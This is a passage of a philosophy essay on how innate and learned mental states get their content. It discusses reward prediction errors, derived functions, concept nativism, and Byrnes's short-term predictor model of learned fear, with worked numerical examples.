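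The sceptic might instead say that the signal only means "strengthen this connection", which is about the estimate's physical form, like the remark about the printer. But the right amount of strengthening depends on how much reward the estimate represents. Pain and Mann accept Shea's conclusion and argue that it also applies to prediction errors about things other than reward, if the brain produces them.

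The prediction error is the best candidate for an innate signal about an internal representation. Hunger and pain concern the body, which is internal to the animal but doesn't represent anything. In Barlassina's theory, pleasure is about an experience, but that theory is much more controversial. The prediction error also avoids the obstacle that Turner and Byrnes described, because the circuit that computes it doesn't need to find the neurons for any learned concept. The circuit only needs to receive an estimate of reward in a form it can subtract.

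So the signal can be about a learned state without being about a learned concept. If the rat's estimate came from its concept of a lever, the error signal would mean that the estimate was too low, not that the concept was mistaken or that a lever was present. Shea's argument also assumes that the estimate already represents an amount of reward. If it doesn't represent anything, the error signal can't be about the estimate's content.

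### What does a reward of 7 mean?

It is easier to call *r* and *V* amounts of reward than to say what they are amounts of. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) ask what a reward of "7" means in a computer model of learning. They compare rewards to the parts of a sentence, whose meaning depends on how they combine. On their account, reward numbers get their meaning from the preferences they express between ways of behaving.

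We can't tell from rewards alone which option an animal prefers, because that also depends on how it combines rewards over time. Suppose that foraging far away brings rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 on successive days, while staying near home brings 4, 0, 0 and 0. If the animal adds up the rewards, foraging far away is better, by 5 to 4. If each day counts half as much as the day before, staying near home is better, because it is still worth 4, while foraging far away is worth 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.

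The size of a number can also be arbitrary. In the standard theory of rational choice, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 3 and adding 10 turns a 7 into a 31 but leaves every preference the same, so a particular number doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of value.

Some preferences can't be expressed by rewards that ignore earlier history. Suppose a rat walks through two rooms and can turn left or right in each. The only acceptable strategies are turning left both times or right both times. Let *L*₂ and *R*₂ be the rewards for turning left and right in the second room, regardless of what happened in the first. Left-left beats left-right only if *L*₂ is greater than *R*₂, and right-right beats right-left only if *R*₂ is greater than *L*₂, so no pair of numbers can meet both conditions. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem that establishes this kind of limit.

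Even when the numbers fit an animal's preferences, they may not show why it prefers one option to another. If a rat's reward circuit registers 7 for sugar water and 2 for plain water, the rat might prefer sugar water for its sweetness or its energy. To tell which, we need to test the rat with something sweet that contains no energy.

### Saccharin

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. Suppose a hungry rat drinks some, likes it, and comes back for more. In this table, "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" apply to desires, which on most of these theories can't be correct or mistaken.

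| Theory | What the state is about | Verdict on saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Whatever reinforces | Satisfied |
| Whyte, original rule | Whatever ends the desire and reinforces | Satisfied if the craving stops |
| Papineau | The effect that the desire was selected to produce | Unsatisfied if that effect is getting sugar |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Whatever the brain treats as a reward | Satisfied |
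| Pober | Whatever the brain expects to be rewarding | Satisfied once the rat has learned to expect the reward |
| Klein and Martínez | What hunger commands | Neither correct nor mistaken |
| Barlassina | More of the same experience | Neither correct nor mistaken |
| Carruthers | Adaptive value | Mistaken, or at least exaggerated |
| de Font-Reaulx | Basic value | Misleading evidence if basic value depends on nourishment |
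| Shea, for the error signal | The difference between the estimate and the reward signal | Correct |

On Carruthers' theory, how inaccurate the rat's pleasure is depends on the rat's needs. If the rat is also thirsty, the water has adaptive value, and the pleasure misrepresents only how much. The theory also implies that signals from the rat's mouth and gut can conflict, because the taste produces pleasure while the gut detects no sugar.

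Dopamine recordings are consistent with both Dretske's and Carruthers's theories. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) report that dopamine neurons follow an animal's preferences between rewards regardless of how many calories the rewards contain. This fits Dretske's view that the animal wants whatever reinforces its behavior. Carruthers would also expect these neurons to respond to saccharin, which has no calories, because he thinks its sweet taste misleads the brain.

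A person who knows that a drink contains saccharin can take that into account. De Font-Reaulx compares a misleading reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The rat can't be told what the drink contains, so only later experience can correct its mistake, if it is one.

The error signal can be correct even if the reward signal is mistaken. Suppose the rat expected a reward of 4 and the sweet taste registered as 10. The error is correctly computed as +6, and with α at 0.5 the estimate rises to 7. This change makes the estimate more accurate if it is about sweetness, but less accurate if it is about energy, because the drink contains none.

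## How learned states acquire functions and content

A rat learns to estimate how rewarding a drink will be, but the theories of function described so far apply most easily to states that evolved, because proper functions depend on past selection. No ancestor of ours survived because it could think about telephones. If a thought has content only because it has a function, it is hard to see how a thought about telephones could have content.

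This problem of novel contents affects most of what adults think about, including overdrawn bank accounts. It also affects desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which presumably nobody has wanted before. People also want sunny weather, but that desire never makes the sun come out, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so.

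### Functions that come from a mechanism

Ruth Millikan's answer is that a new thing can get its function from the mechanism that made it. One of her examples is a chameleon that changes colour to hide (real chameleons also do it to signal to one another and to control their temperature). Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a tartan blanket, which no chameleon has ever done:

1. The mechanism that arranges the pigment in the skin spread because it made earlier chameleons match whatever they were sitting on. Its function is to produce a skin that matches the background, whatever the background is.
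2. On a tartan blanket, the mechanism can perform this function only by producing a tartan skin.
3. The tartan pattern therefore has the function of matching the blanket, even though no such pattern ever helped a chameleon before.

This is a *derived function*. The new pattern can also be defective. If the skin turns out spotted, it fails to do what it is supposed to do. The mechanism's history and the blanket together determine what that is.

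Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, explains how Millikan extends this to thought. For her, a concept of a thing is an ability to recognise it on different occasions, so that what someone learns about it on one occasion is useful on the next. Evolution favoured a general capacity for acquiring such abilities. This capacity produces an ability to recognise telephones in someone who keeps coming across them. The new ability has the derived function of recognising telephones, so someone who takes a hairdryer for a telephone is making a mistake.

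Burnston doubts that this works for things nobody can perceive. We know helium by its signs, such as making balloons rise, making people dizzy if they inhale it, and boiling at a certain temperature. The general capacity is for recognising things in the environment, so the concept of helium is not about patterns on the retina. But balloons and thermometers are also in the environment, so the concept's function might be to recognise helium or to recognise whatever produces this set of signs. Millikan usually settles such questions by asking what the consumer needs, but no consumer evolved to use thoughts about helium, and general reasoning works equally well with either content. Quail tracks don't raise this problem, because people can also see quail leaving them.

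The two contents would apply to different cases only if some other gas produced all the same signs. So Burnston's objection is compatible with the concept having a function, and concerns how precisely that function determines the concept's content. The objection is still relevant to learned fears, because many people fear viruses that they know only through symptoms and test results.

### States recruited by reward

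Fred Dretske held that a learned state gets its function from the animal's own past. In his example, a rat that learns to press a lever when it sees a light has an inner state that registers the light, as well as a desire for food.

Suppose the light is on half the time, and the lever delivers food only when it is on. One state in the rat's brain, A, occurs only when the light is on, and another, B, occurs at random. Pressing the lever during A always brings food, but pressing it during B brings food only half the time, so reward strengthens the connection from A to pressing more than the connection from B. Dretske says that the brain *recruits* A as a cause of pressing because A indicates the light. From then on, A has the function of indicating the light, and if a knock on the head set A off while the light was off, A would misrepresent the light as being on.

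The reward circuit is innate, but it need not contain anything about lights or levers. The same process could give a function to a state that indicates a ringing telephone. In 1988 Dretske still thought that only learning could provide the kind of content that explains behaviour. On this view, the infant's spider alarm might have content, but that content would not explain why the infant pulls back.

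### Would every learned concept mean a reward?

On Dretske's account, the content of a learned state is what it indicated when the brain recruited it, in this case the light. The reward explains why the brain recruited the state but is not part of its content, so learned concepts do not all mean something like "reward here".

Millikan's and Papineau's rules give a different answer for the same training. Pressing the lever succeeded only when it brought food, so under either rule the rat's state means "pressing brings food now".

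| What happens after training | Dretske: "the light is on" | Millikan and Papineau: "pressing brings food now" |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on and the lever works | Correct | Correct |
| The light is on but someone has unplugged the food dispenser | Correct | Mistaken |
| A knock sets off the state in the dark, and the lever happens to deliver food | Mistaken | Correct |

On theories that focus on the consumer, a state with a single rewarded use comes to be about the reward. A learned fear can be like this. If a rat freezes at a tone that has come before electric shocks, its state means "shock coming" on these theories and "tone" on Dretske's.

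Papineau holds that a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it combines with. If someone who wants food looks in the fridge, the belief behind this action is that there is food in the fridge. A belief with many uses is about what they all depend on, even when those uses bring different rewards, as in Bergman's example of a fly in the room.

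Papineau's rule needs adjustment because people act on many beliefs at once. The person looking for food also has beliefs about where the fridge is and how to get there. Papineau therefore compares sets of beliefs that share one member, to find what that member contributes. But even if all the beliefs are true, success depends on conditions the person may never have thought about, such as enough oxygen in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia says it is unclear how to amend the rule to allow for these conditions.

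Papineau could explain John's desire about his iPhone in a similar way. Once some basic beliefs and desires have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can combine these concepts into desires that nobody has had before. On this account, John's desire can have content without a history of its own, as long as the concepts in it have one.

### Is learning a kind of selection?

Papineau thinks such concepts and beliefs can get functions directly, because learning is itself a form of selection. In his example, a child points at various things and says "blue", and adults approve only when the thing is blue. Their approval preserves the child's tendency to have the right belief when something blue is present, much as survival preserves a useful trait.

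*Learning and Selection* (2008) tests this idea against a general definition of selection. Selection requires repeated cycles in which items vary, their differences affect how they fare, and those that fare better leave more copies. A pigeon learning to peck a button for food seems to meet the definition. It tries many behaviours, and because only pecking the button brings food, it pecks it more and more often.

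Much human learning does not work this way:

- **Colours.** Infants can distinguish colours at four months, long before anyone could reward them for saying "blue". The approval could therefore teach them only what the word means, and children learn words perfectly well without it.
- **Facts from books.** Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France remembers the fact and forgets the typeface. They do not first try out the belief that Paris is the capital of Spain and find that it works less well.
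- **Trial and error.** A gardener spends five years testing ideas about how to grow tomatoes, and modifies the ones that show promise. The idea that finally works is the one the gardener stops modifying, so it survives but leaves no descendants. The paper allows that each occasion of recalling the idea might count as a copy of the last.

Justin Garson avoids the problem about copies by using a broader definition of selection. He counts a process as selection if some items last longer than their rivals because of what they do, even if none of them reproduces. Competition between neural connections would then count as selection. If several connections compete for a place on the same cell and one remains, its function is to do whatever kept it there.

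One objection to this definition is that it includes too much. Waves on a beach wear away the soft rocks and leave the hard ones, but a rock's hardness isn't *for* anything. Garson replies that the items must compete, so that the success of one reduces the chances of another. The connections compete in this way, unlike the rocks. His reply seems adequate, but it gives functions to individual connections, and a concept presumably depends on many of them. We would still need to know how their functions combine into a concept of telephones.

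*Learning and Selection* also argues that selection for concepts would not be enough to give beliefs functions. Suppose parts from several broken devices fall together by accident and form something that opens cans. The blade is for cutting and the handle is for turning, but the whole thing isn't for anything. Similarly, a belief would not get a function just because the concepts in it had functions. *Learning and Selection* accepts that a belief could still get its content from its concepts, but then a state can have content without having a function of its own.

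These objections count against treating all learning as selection, but not against derived functions. A belief that comes from a book is still produced by mechanisms that evolved because they produced accurate beliefs. Selection by reward may be the right account of a conditioned fear, but a fear that comes from reading about a disease needs something more like Millikan's account.

### History and the individual

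In *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, Rama (2024) objects to any theory that uses evolutionary history to explain an individual's states. Natural selection explains why a type of trait became common in a population, but a mistake happens in one individual at a particular time, and its causes are in that individual. If a drug makes someone misperceive the plant on their balcony, we learn why by studying what the drug did to their brain, not their ancestors. Selection also does not distinguish states that represent from things that do not, since hands evolved too but are not about anything.

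The point about hands is the weaker part of the objection, because Millikan, Papineau and Shea also require features that the individual has now, such as a mechanism that uses the state to guide behaviour. History provides only the standard of correctness. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery may be physically identical, but only the banknote is legal tender, because it came from the central bank.

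Rama is right that a standard doesn't explain how anything works. The theory of derived functions assumes that some mechanism produces a concept of telephones when a person encounters telephones, but doesn't describe the mechanism. Dretske's account is less open to this objection, because the relevant history took place in the rat's own brain and strengthened a connection there.

### What "innate" means

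Rama also criticises sorting representations into innate and learned, because calling a trait innate explains little about how it develops. The word is ambiguous. Many researchers call a trait innate if it develops in every normal environment. Gross and Rey point out in *Innateness* that this definition would include the belief that one has a nose, which practically everyone acquires but presumably learns. Heritability is no better as a definition. Having five fingers on each hand seems innate, but differences in the number of fingers might owe little to genes, because most people with fewer than five may have lost some in accidents.

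Three other senses are common in discussions of innate concepts:

- **No information processing.** The animal does not acquire the representation by processing information. It might simply mature, as teeth do, or a stimulus might switch it on without teaching the animal anything.
- **Poor surroundings.** The animal would acquire the representation even if its surroundings contained much less information than the representation does. This allows some learning, as long as built-in knowledge guides it.
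- **No outside cause.** Nothing the animal encounters causes it to acquire the representation. Only normal environments count here, because every trait depends on not starving.

Some philosophers think that if a representation is innate, its content must depend only on what is inside the head. Causal theories of content deny that content is ever purely internal, so the two ideas seem to conflict. Whether they do depends on the causal theory:

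- **Possible causes.** A state is about what *would* reliably cause it, even if the animal never meets any.
- **Past causes.** A state is about what *has* caused it in the animal's life, in whatever way the theory specifies.
- **Causes of acquisition.** A state is about whatever caused the animal to acquire it.

Only one of the nine combinations is contradictory. If nothing outside the animal caused it to acquire a representation, the representation can't be about the outside thing that caused the animal to acquire it.

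The theory of past causes is also consistent with the absence of any outside cause. Suppose a woman's alarm circuit has fired at 300 spiders. On this theory, these encounters make the alarm about spiders. Suppose also that if she had met five spiders and 300 crickets, only the spiders would have set it off, and that if she had had different genes, only the crickets would have. Then her genes explain why she has a spider alarm rather than a cricket alarm. The encounters are part of what it is for the alarm to be about spiders, which is different from causing her to have such an alarm.

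The other combinations are easier to accept. A circuit can mature without any experience and still be one that spiders would set off. A single encounter with a spider could also trigger an animal to acquire a representation without any information processing. So the spider circuit can be innate in any of these senses and still be about something outside the head. If past causes determine content, genetically identical twins could even have innate alarms about different animals because they grew up among different animals.

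### Fodor's innate concepts

If a concept of telephones were innate, nobody would need to explain how people learn it. Jerry Fodor defended this surprising view for nearly all the concepts that single words express. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Leaving aside miracles and futuristic technology, people either build a concept out of simpler ones or have it innately.
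2. A concept that people build out of simpler ones has those simpler concepts as parts.
3. The concepts that single words express mostly have no such parts.
4. Therefore these concepts are mostly innate.

Fodor supported the first premise by describing a typical experiment on concept learning. An experimenter shows someone a series of cards and says which of them are "flurg", until the person works out that "flurg" means green. But to consider this hypothesis, they must already be able to think about green things, so they have learned a new word rather than a new concept.

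To support the third premise, Fodor pointed out how hard it is to define ordinary words. Defining "to paint" as "to cover with paint" is too broad, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint without painting them. Requiring that someone cover the thing intentionally doesn't fix the definition, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the tip of his brush with paint and was not painting his brush.

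An average American high-school graduate knows about 60,000 words, so on Fodor's view people have at least that many innate concepts. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburettors. Gross and Rey reply with an analogy to the immune system. According to work by Niels Jerne, the body has antibodies before it meets the substances that trigger them. Concepts might likewise be present before anything triggers them. But a concept that had been present but unused since the Stone Age would have no history of success, so a theory based on proper functions could not explain why it was about carburettors. Fodor's own theory of content doesn't rely on functions.

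Laurence and Margolis think that Putnam's objection misses what is wrong with the argument. They reject the first premise, because people can learn a concept that has no parts if learning connects it to the world in the right way. They illustrate this with Fodor's own theory, on which a concept is about dogs if dogs cause it and other things cause it only because dogs do. For example, a cat on a dark night might make someone think "dog", but it wouldn't if dogs didn't also make them think "dog".

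A child could acquire such a concept like this:

1. The child sees an unfamiliar animal and starts a new mental file for it.
2. The child adds information about how the animal looks, moves and sounds, giving most weight to its shape.
3. The child assumes that animals of this kind share some hidden nature that makes them what they are.
4. The child applies the file to anything with the right appearance, but stops applying it to something that turns out to have the wrong nature, such as a lifelike toy.

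Experiments provide evidence that children have the tendencies this requires. Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds a name for a new object. The children accepted the name for other objects of the same shape 95% of the time, but for objects of a different shape only 60% of the time. Gelman and Wellman asked four- and five-year-olds whether a dog would still be a dog if it lost its insides or its fur. The children were more likely to say no if it lost its insides.

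This proposal explains how a concept can begin with cues and still be about a kind of animal. The child's assumption about hidden natures sets the standard of error, so no reward or punishment is needed. But the assumption doesn't completely determine the content. Dogs share a hidden nature with other dogs, but they also share one with all mammals, so something else must determine how wide the category is. Laurence and Margolis also accept that their example inherits any problems with Fodor's theory of content.

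### Innate analysers and innate types

The psychologist Susan Carey gives innate concepts a smaller role. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that infants start with a few core concepts, including object and agent. Their reference depends on innate input analysers, perceptual mechanisms that evolution shaped to pick out certain kinds of thing. An infant's concept of an agent is about agents because an analyser connects it to them. This connection can stay the same while the child's beliefs about agents change, so a child and an adult can think about the same things.

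Carey's proposal has the same problem as the frog's detector. If the analyser responds to things that start moving by themselves, a clockwork toy will trigger it. The infant has then mistaken the toy for an agent only if the analyser's function is to detect agents.

Carey thinks people acquire more advanced concepts by *bootstrapping*. They first learn new symbols as placeholders, along with diagrams and statements they only partly understand, and then gradually work out how these fit together. Gross and Rey object that it is unclear which of the statements determine the new concept's meaning and which only express beliefs about the world. When Darwin proposed that humans were primates, he contradicted creationists, so he must have been using the same concept of a human as they were, despite their different beliefs about humans.

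H. Clark Barrett, an anthropologist who studies how children learn about dangerous animals, suggests that evolution supplies *types*, such as "dangerous animal", and learning supplies their *instances*. In imprinting, for example, a chick is born ready to follow a mother but has to learn which bird she is. Similarly, a child could be born ready to learn which animals are dangerous without having an innate concept of a lion or a shark.

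Barrett's view fits well with derived functions. If the type has the function of collecting dangerous animals, each new instance has the derived function of standing for a dangerous animal. A child who is told that a harmless lizard is deadly and believes it then has a mistaken instance, even if nobody finds out and the child never meets the lizard. The instance is mistaken whether or not the lizard looks like anything that threatened our ancestors.

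It might also make Turner's argument less of an obstacle. Genes can't specify where in the brain the concept of a shark will form, but they might specify where the type is and connect it to the alarm circuit. The brain would then need a way to link what it learns about sharks to the type. A cue such as the sight of teeth can't make that link directly for a child who has only heard about sharks from a parent.

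## A proposed mechanism: innate signals as teachers

A child who has only heard about sharks can still be afraid of them, so the connection between the concept and the alarm can't depend on having seen a shark. Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that would explain this. Although genes can't wire the alarm to the concept in advance, they can build a circuit that receives the child's thoughts and learns which ones tend to come just before the alarm. The innate signal acts as a teacher by marking when the circuit should have responded.

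The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* builds its account in stages, starting with crude innate detectors, such as the one for skittering spiders. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the learning circuit, but less confident about the later stages. He calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### The short-term predictor

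Byrnes calls the learning circuit a *short-term predictor*. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, he explains it with an example from golf. Someone shouts "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits you in the face. If this happens often enough, you will start to flinch at the shout. The circuit responsible needs three connections:

- **Context:** signals from elsewhere in the brain that might help with the prediction.
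- **Output:** the circuit's own signal, which here causes the flinch.
- **Supervisor:** a signal that arrives slightly later and shows what the output should have been, which here comes from the blow to the face.

In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens the connection to the output from any context signal that is often active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor. Most context signals can be irrelevant, because the circuit will not strengthen their connections.

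Genes could also wire a flinch directly to a simple cue, such as a shape that rapidly grows larger. That would work from birth, whereas a predictor usually has to learn from painful experience. But a predictor can learn to flinch in a particular low-ceilinged cave that no ancestor ever entered. It can also use learned knowledge, such as the knowledge that you are playing golf. Genes only have to connect the predictor to a large enough part of the brain.

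In the spider example, the context is everything the person is currently thinking, and the supervisor is the alarm that the innate detector sets off. The predictor's output feeds back into the same alarm, so the predictor can trigger it without the detector. When the brainstem has no evidence of its own, it accepts the predictor's output, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". When it has evidence, such as a spider in view or a painful bite, it overrides the output, and the predictor learns from the difference.

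This explains why the friend's remark about a spider on the wall makes the listener's heart race. The remark activates the listener's concept of a spider, the predictor responds to that concept, and nothing in the brainstem contradicts the prediction. Byrnes thinks the brain has many such predictors, mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions, for reactions as different as goosebumps and the release of digestive enzymes.

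### Learning a link

Byrnes doesn't commit himself to an exact formula, but he describes a circuit that subtracts its output from the correct answer and uses the error to adjust its connections. A simple rule of this kind, similar to the one for estimates of reward, is

*w* ← *w* + α(*s* − *wx*)*x*.

Here *x* is 1 when the person is thinking of a spider and 0 otherwise, *s* is 1 when the innate detector sets off the alarm and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the strength of the link between the thought and the alarm. The predictor's output is *wx*, and α is again the learning rate.

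Suppose α is 0.2 and the link starts at 0. The first time a spider sets off the alarm, the error is 1, so the link rises to 0.20. The second time, the error is 0.8, so the link rises by 0.16 to 0.36. After *n* encounters the link is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten. By then the thought of a spider produces an alarm almost nine-tenths as strong as the detector does.

Now suppose all the encounters happen in the same corner of a basement. The predictor has a second link, from the corner, and its output is the sum of the two links' contributions. The rule adjusts both links by the same error, as long as the person is aware of both the spider and the corner.

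| Stage | Spider link | Corner link |
|---|---|---|
| After five encounters with a spider in the corner | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| After ten calm visits to the corner | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| After five more encounters there | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| After ten more calm visits | 0.69 | 0.03 |

At first the predictor can't distinguish the corner's effect from the effect of thinking of spiders. On a calm visit, the corner is present without the alarm, so its link shrinks by a fifth. The spider link stays the same because the person isn't thinking of spiders. If the pattern continued, the spider link would approach 1 and the corner link would fall almost to 0.

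Calm visits have this effect only if the brainstem overrides the prediction. If it accepts the prediction, the predicted alarm counts as the correct answer, so *s* equals *wx*, the error is 0 and the link doesn't change. Byrnes illustrates this with a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. Burns stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder in the middle of a stage and was terrified for about 15 minutes. Then the fear suddenly disappeared, and he loved climbing ladders after that.

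In Byrnes's explanation, the predictor was confirming its own output for most of that time, until an innate circuit shut down the reaction because nothing was happening. This gave the predictor an error to learn from. The story fits the model, but it is one man's recollection. A single correction with α at 0.2 would have removed only a fifth of the fear, so the override must have led to many corrections or a very large one.

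Fear can also spread from one thought to another. When a person's thoughts change and the brainstem has no evidence, the predictor's new output serves as the correct answer for its previous one. Suppose a parent tells a child who has never seen a shark that sharks bite, and the thought of a bite already produces an output of 0.8. If the child thinks of a shark and then of a bite, the shark link rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This fear still comes indirectly from an innate signal, the pain of earlier bites. Byrnes has reasoned through this model but has not simulated it.

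### Which thoughts get linked

The rule could easily link the alarm to the wrong thing. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, the thought just before the alarm is about the singer.

Byrnes thinks attention helps prevent this mistake. People can imagine one thing while looking at another, because the parts of the cortex that form the image don't have to match what the eyes receive. When the spider detector turns the eyes towards a spider, it also draws attention to what they see. The person's thought now has to fit the scene in front of them, so they think about the spider instead of the singer.

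The brain can also vary the learning rate, α. If α is 0 during the interruption, the daydream does not become linked to the alarm. Once the person is thinking about the spider, α can return to its usual value. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* used a similar example, which Byrnes removed in 2026 because he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly. He still thinks the brain solves the problem in roughly this way, but is unsure which chemical signals are involved.

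A commenter objected that the filter isn't selective enough. Someone who sees a spider land on an exercise bike in a basement also pays attention to the bike, so the model seems to predict a fear of exercise bikes. Byrnes first replied that attention shifts about ten times a second and would mostly be on the spider. He then accepted that the person would learn something about the bike, but thought the effect would usually be too weak to notice. It would be stronger if the person returned to the same bike in the same basement, or if spiders had jumped out of five different bikes. Uneventful encounters with bikes would weaken it.

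The learning rule gives a better answer for people who already fear spiders. If the spider link is 0.89, the spider already predicts most of the alarm, so the error is only 0.11 and the bike's link rises by about 0.02. For someone with no earlier link, the bike and the spider would each gain 0.20, and only later experience would separate them. The model therefore predicts that people who are new to spiders are more likely to develop odd fears of whatever else was there.

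### Other people's feelings

Byrnes uses the same parts, with less confidence, to explain how an innate circuit could respond to another person's feelings. He begins with a predictor that learns about a person's own feelings. Its context is that person's learned concepts of inner states, such as stress or anger, and its supervisor is the actual state of their body. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents particular information.

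This predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body. Without that restriction, reading a novel could undo what it has learned, because a reader following an enraged character has the concept of rage in mind while feeling calm or only mildly angry. If the link from rage to bodily arousal started at 0.89, learning from ten such moments with a calm body would reduce it to 0.10.

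Now suppose that a colleague called Zoe walks up looking stressed. Her face and voice trigger innate detectors for human beings, and these set off what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex:

1. The reflex draws attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the person's own body.
2. The person's concepts of feelings no longer have to match their own body, so they settle into whatever fits the thought of Zoe. In this case the concept of stress becomes active.
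3. The predictor responds to this concept as it would if the person were stressed.
4. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the output on to the innate circuits for social reactions.

These circuits can then react to Zoe's stress, even though genes could not have specified what stress would look like in Zoe. A learned association between Zoe and stress is enough, so the person doesn't have to imagine being her.

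Byrnes suggests that the further reaction depends on whether the brain has marked the other person as a friend, whose pleasure feels good, or an enemy, whose pleasure feels bad. The reflex is especially active when someone makes eye contact or speaks to us, which is when they are probably thinking about us. Byrnes thinks this leads people to want others to feel good about them in particular, which would help explain why Rita's insult hurts.

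Another commenter doubted that thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy for the predictor to respond to both. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling, and that feelings work the same way. The reply shows that the thoughts share a concept, but not that the predictor depends on it. If a person's own stress always comes with a tight chest, the tightness and the concept of stress would share the link, as the spider and the corner did at first, and each would end up near 0.5. Zoe's stress would activate only the concept, so the output would be about half as strong. That seems reasonable, because other people's feelings usually affect us less than our own.

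The proposal implies that social instincts could respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the brainstem can't use that information, because it has no innate signal for saxophones. Byrnes thinks this matches everyday experience, but he doesn't have direct evidence that the brain contains such a circuit.

### When learned codes drift

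A link from certain neurons to the alarm is useful only while those neurons still represent spiders. This dependence is a particular problem for a predictor that is no longer being taught. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13*, Byrnes's post on symbol grounding, describes how goslings might learn to follow their mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector, which also responds to a boot or a box, teaches a predictor what the mother looks like, and then the teaching stops permanently.

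A commenter pointed out that if the gosling's learned representations keep changing, the predictor will gradually lose accuracy. Byrnes replied that this might not happen, or that some other mechanism might take over as the goose grows up. He also considered letting the predictor update itself whenever it was more than 95% confident, but thought it might start responding to patterns in noise.

Representations in the cortex change over time. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from mice that repeatedly ran through a virtual maze they had already learned. Within two weeks, 60% of the neurons strongly tuned to a location changed their preferred location. A formula fitted to one day's recordings to estimate a mouse's position from its neural activity was less accurate on days further from that one.

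Rule and colleagues found that the formula could keep up if its weights changed by about 12–25% per session. An error-correcting rule like the one in the spider example could make these changes, but the researchers gave it the mouse's true position. A spider predictor gets a correct answer only when a detector or a bite provides one. Thinking about spiders wouldn't be enough, because the predictor's own weakened output would then serve as the correct answer. Fears that last for years without a new encounter are therefore somewhat hard to explain with this model.

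Byrnes argues that representations must be basically stable after early childhood, since adults can remember events from decades earlier. But stable memories don't show that the neurons behind them are stable, since the mice also kept performing well while their neurons changed.

The brain might be able to correct for drift without a teacher. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, built a model that uses the tendency of certain neurons to be active together to track changes. It works better if a few neurons change a lot than if all of them change slightly, and recordings from mice contained large changes of this kind. The model is meant to show what is possible in the best case, and nobody knows whether the brain corrects for drift this way.

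Drift also seems to preserve some structure. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), Peters, Hope and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. The correlation between the activity patterns for the same place fell from 0.47 in neighbouring sessions to 0.12 in those furthest apart. But the relations between the patterns for different places stayed much the same. This could make correction easier, because a few familiar examples would show how the others had changed. A fixed link would still fail, because it depends on particular neurons.

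Some of the measured drift may be harmless. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that changes in how easily neurons fire could produce drift while the brain's own readout stays stable. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in a stimulus. All these recordings come from mice and concern places or images, so a human concept of a spider may drift at a different rate.

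### What the trained link is about

Byrnes's mechanism separates the innate detector from the alarm reaction. When a friend mentions a spider, the predictor sets off the reaction while the detector stays inactive. Learning has given the reaction a new trigger, but that is no reason to think the detector's content has changed, because the detector has the same evolutionary history as in infancy and still responds to the same movements.

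The predictor's output is harder to interpret. It might mean that the alarm is about to go off, or that there is danger nearby. Both are more plausible than the idea that it is about the concept of a spider. The output responds to that concept, but the concept is an earlier step in the process, like the image on the retina, and none of the function-based theories implies that the output is about it.

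Learning adjusts the output to match the next innate signal, which seems to support the first answer. On that view, the output is like the reward prediction error in being about another signal in the brain, though not necessarily about that signal's content.

On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, the output means that there is danger, rather than that there is a venomous spider, because the alarm it sets off also prepares the body for other threats, such as snakes and falls.

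The two answers disagree about some cases. If someone knows that a clockwork spider is about to spring out of a box, the output is correct as a prediction of the alarm but mistaken about danger. If someone learns that a venomous spider is sitting still under the pillow, the output is correct about danger but mistaken as a prediction of the alarm, because the innate detector won't fire at something that doesn't move. Someone who often saw motionless venomous spiders and never came to harm would gradually lose the fear. The output would then predict the alarm better but be a worse guide to danger.

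The predictor's output still seems better described as signalling danger than as signalling the alarm. Predicting an alarm is useful only because it lets the animal prepare for a threat, and this is presumably why the predictor evolved. The output would then have the derived function of signalling danger, which it would perform by predicting the alarm. The predictor also has more than one teaching signal. A bite from a motionless spider would supply an error signal even though the movement detector had missed the spider.

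The link has much less to do with what the *concept* is about. Byrnes thinks the cortex forms concepts mainly by learning to predict sensory input, not by learning what leads to reward or alarm. Someone whose spider link faded to 0 would still know what spiders are. In Harnad's mushroom story, by contrast, sickness trained the category itself. On Byrnes's account, an adult's alarmed thought of a spider combines a concept about spiders with an alarm about danger. Innate signals explain the alarm and may also influence the concept by directing attention, but something else has to make it a concept of spiders.

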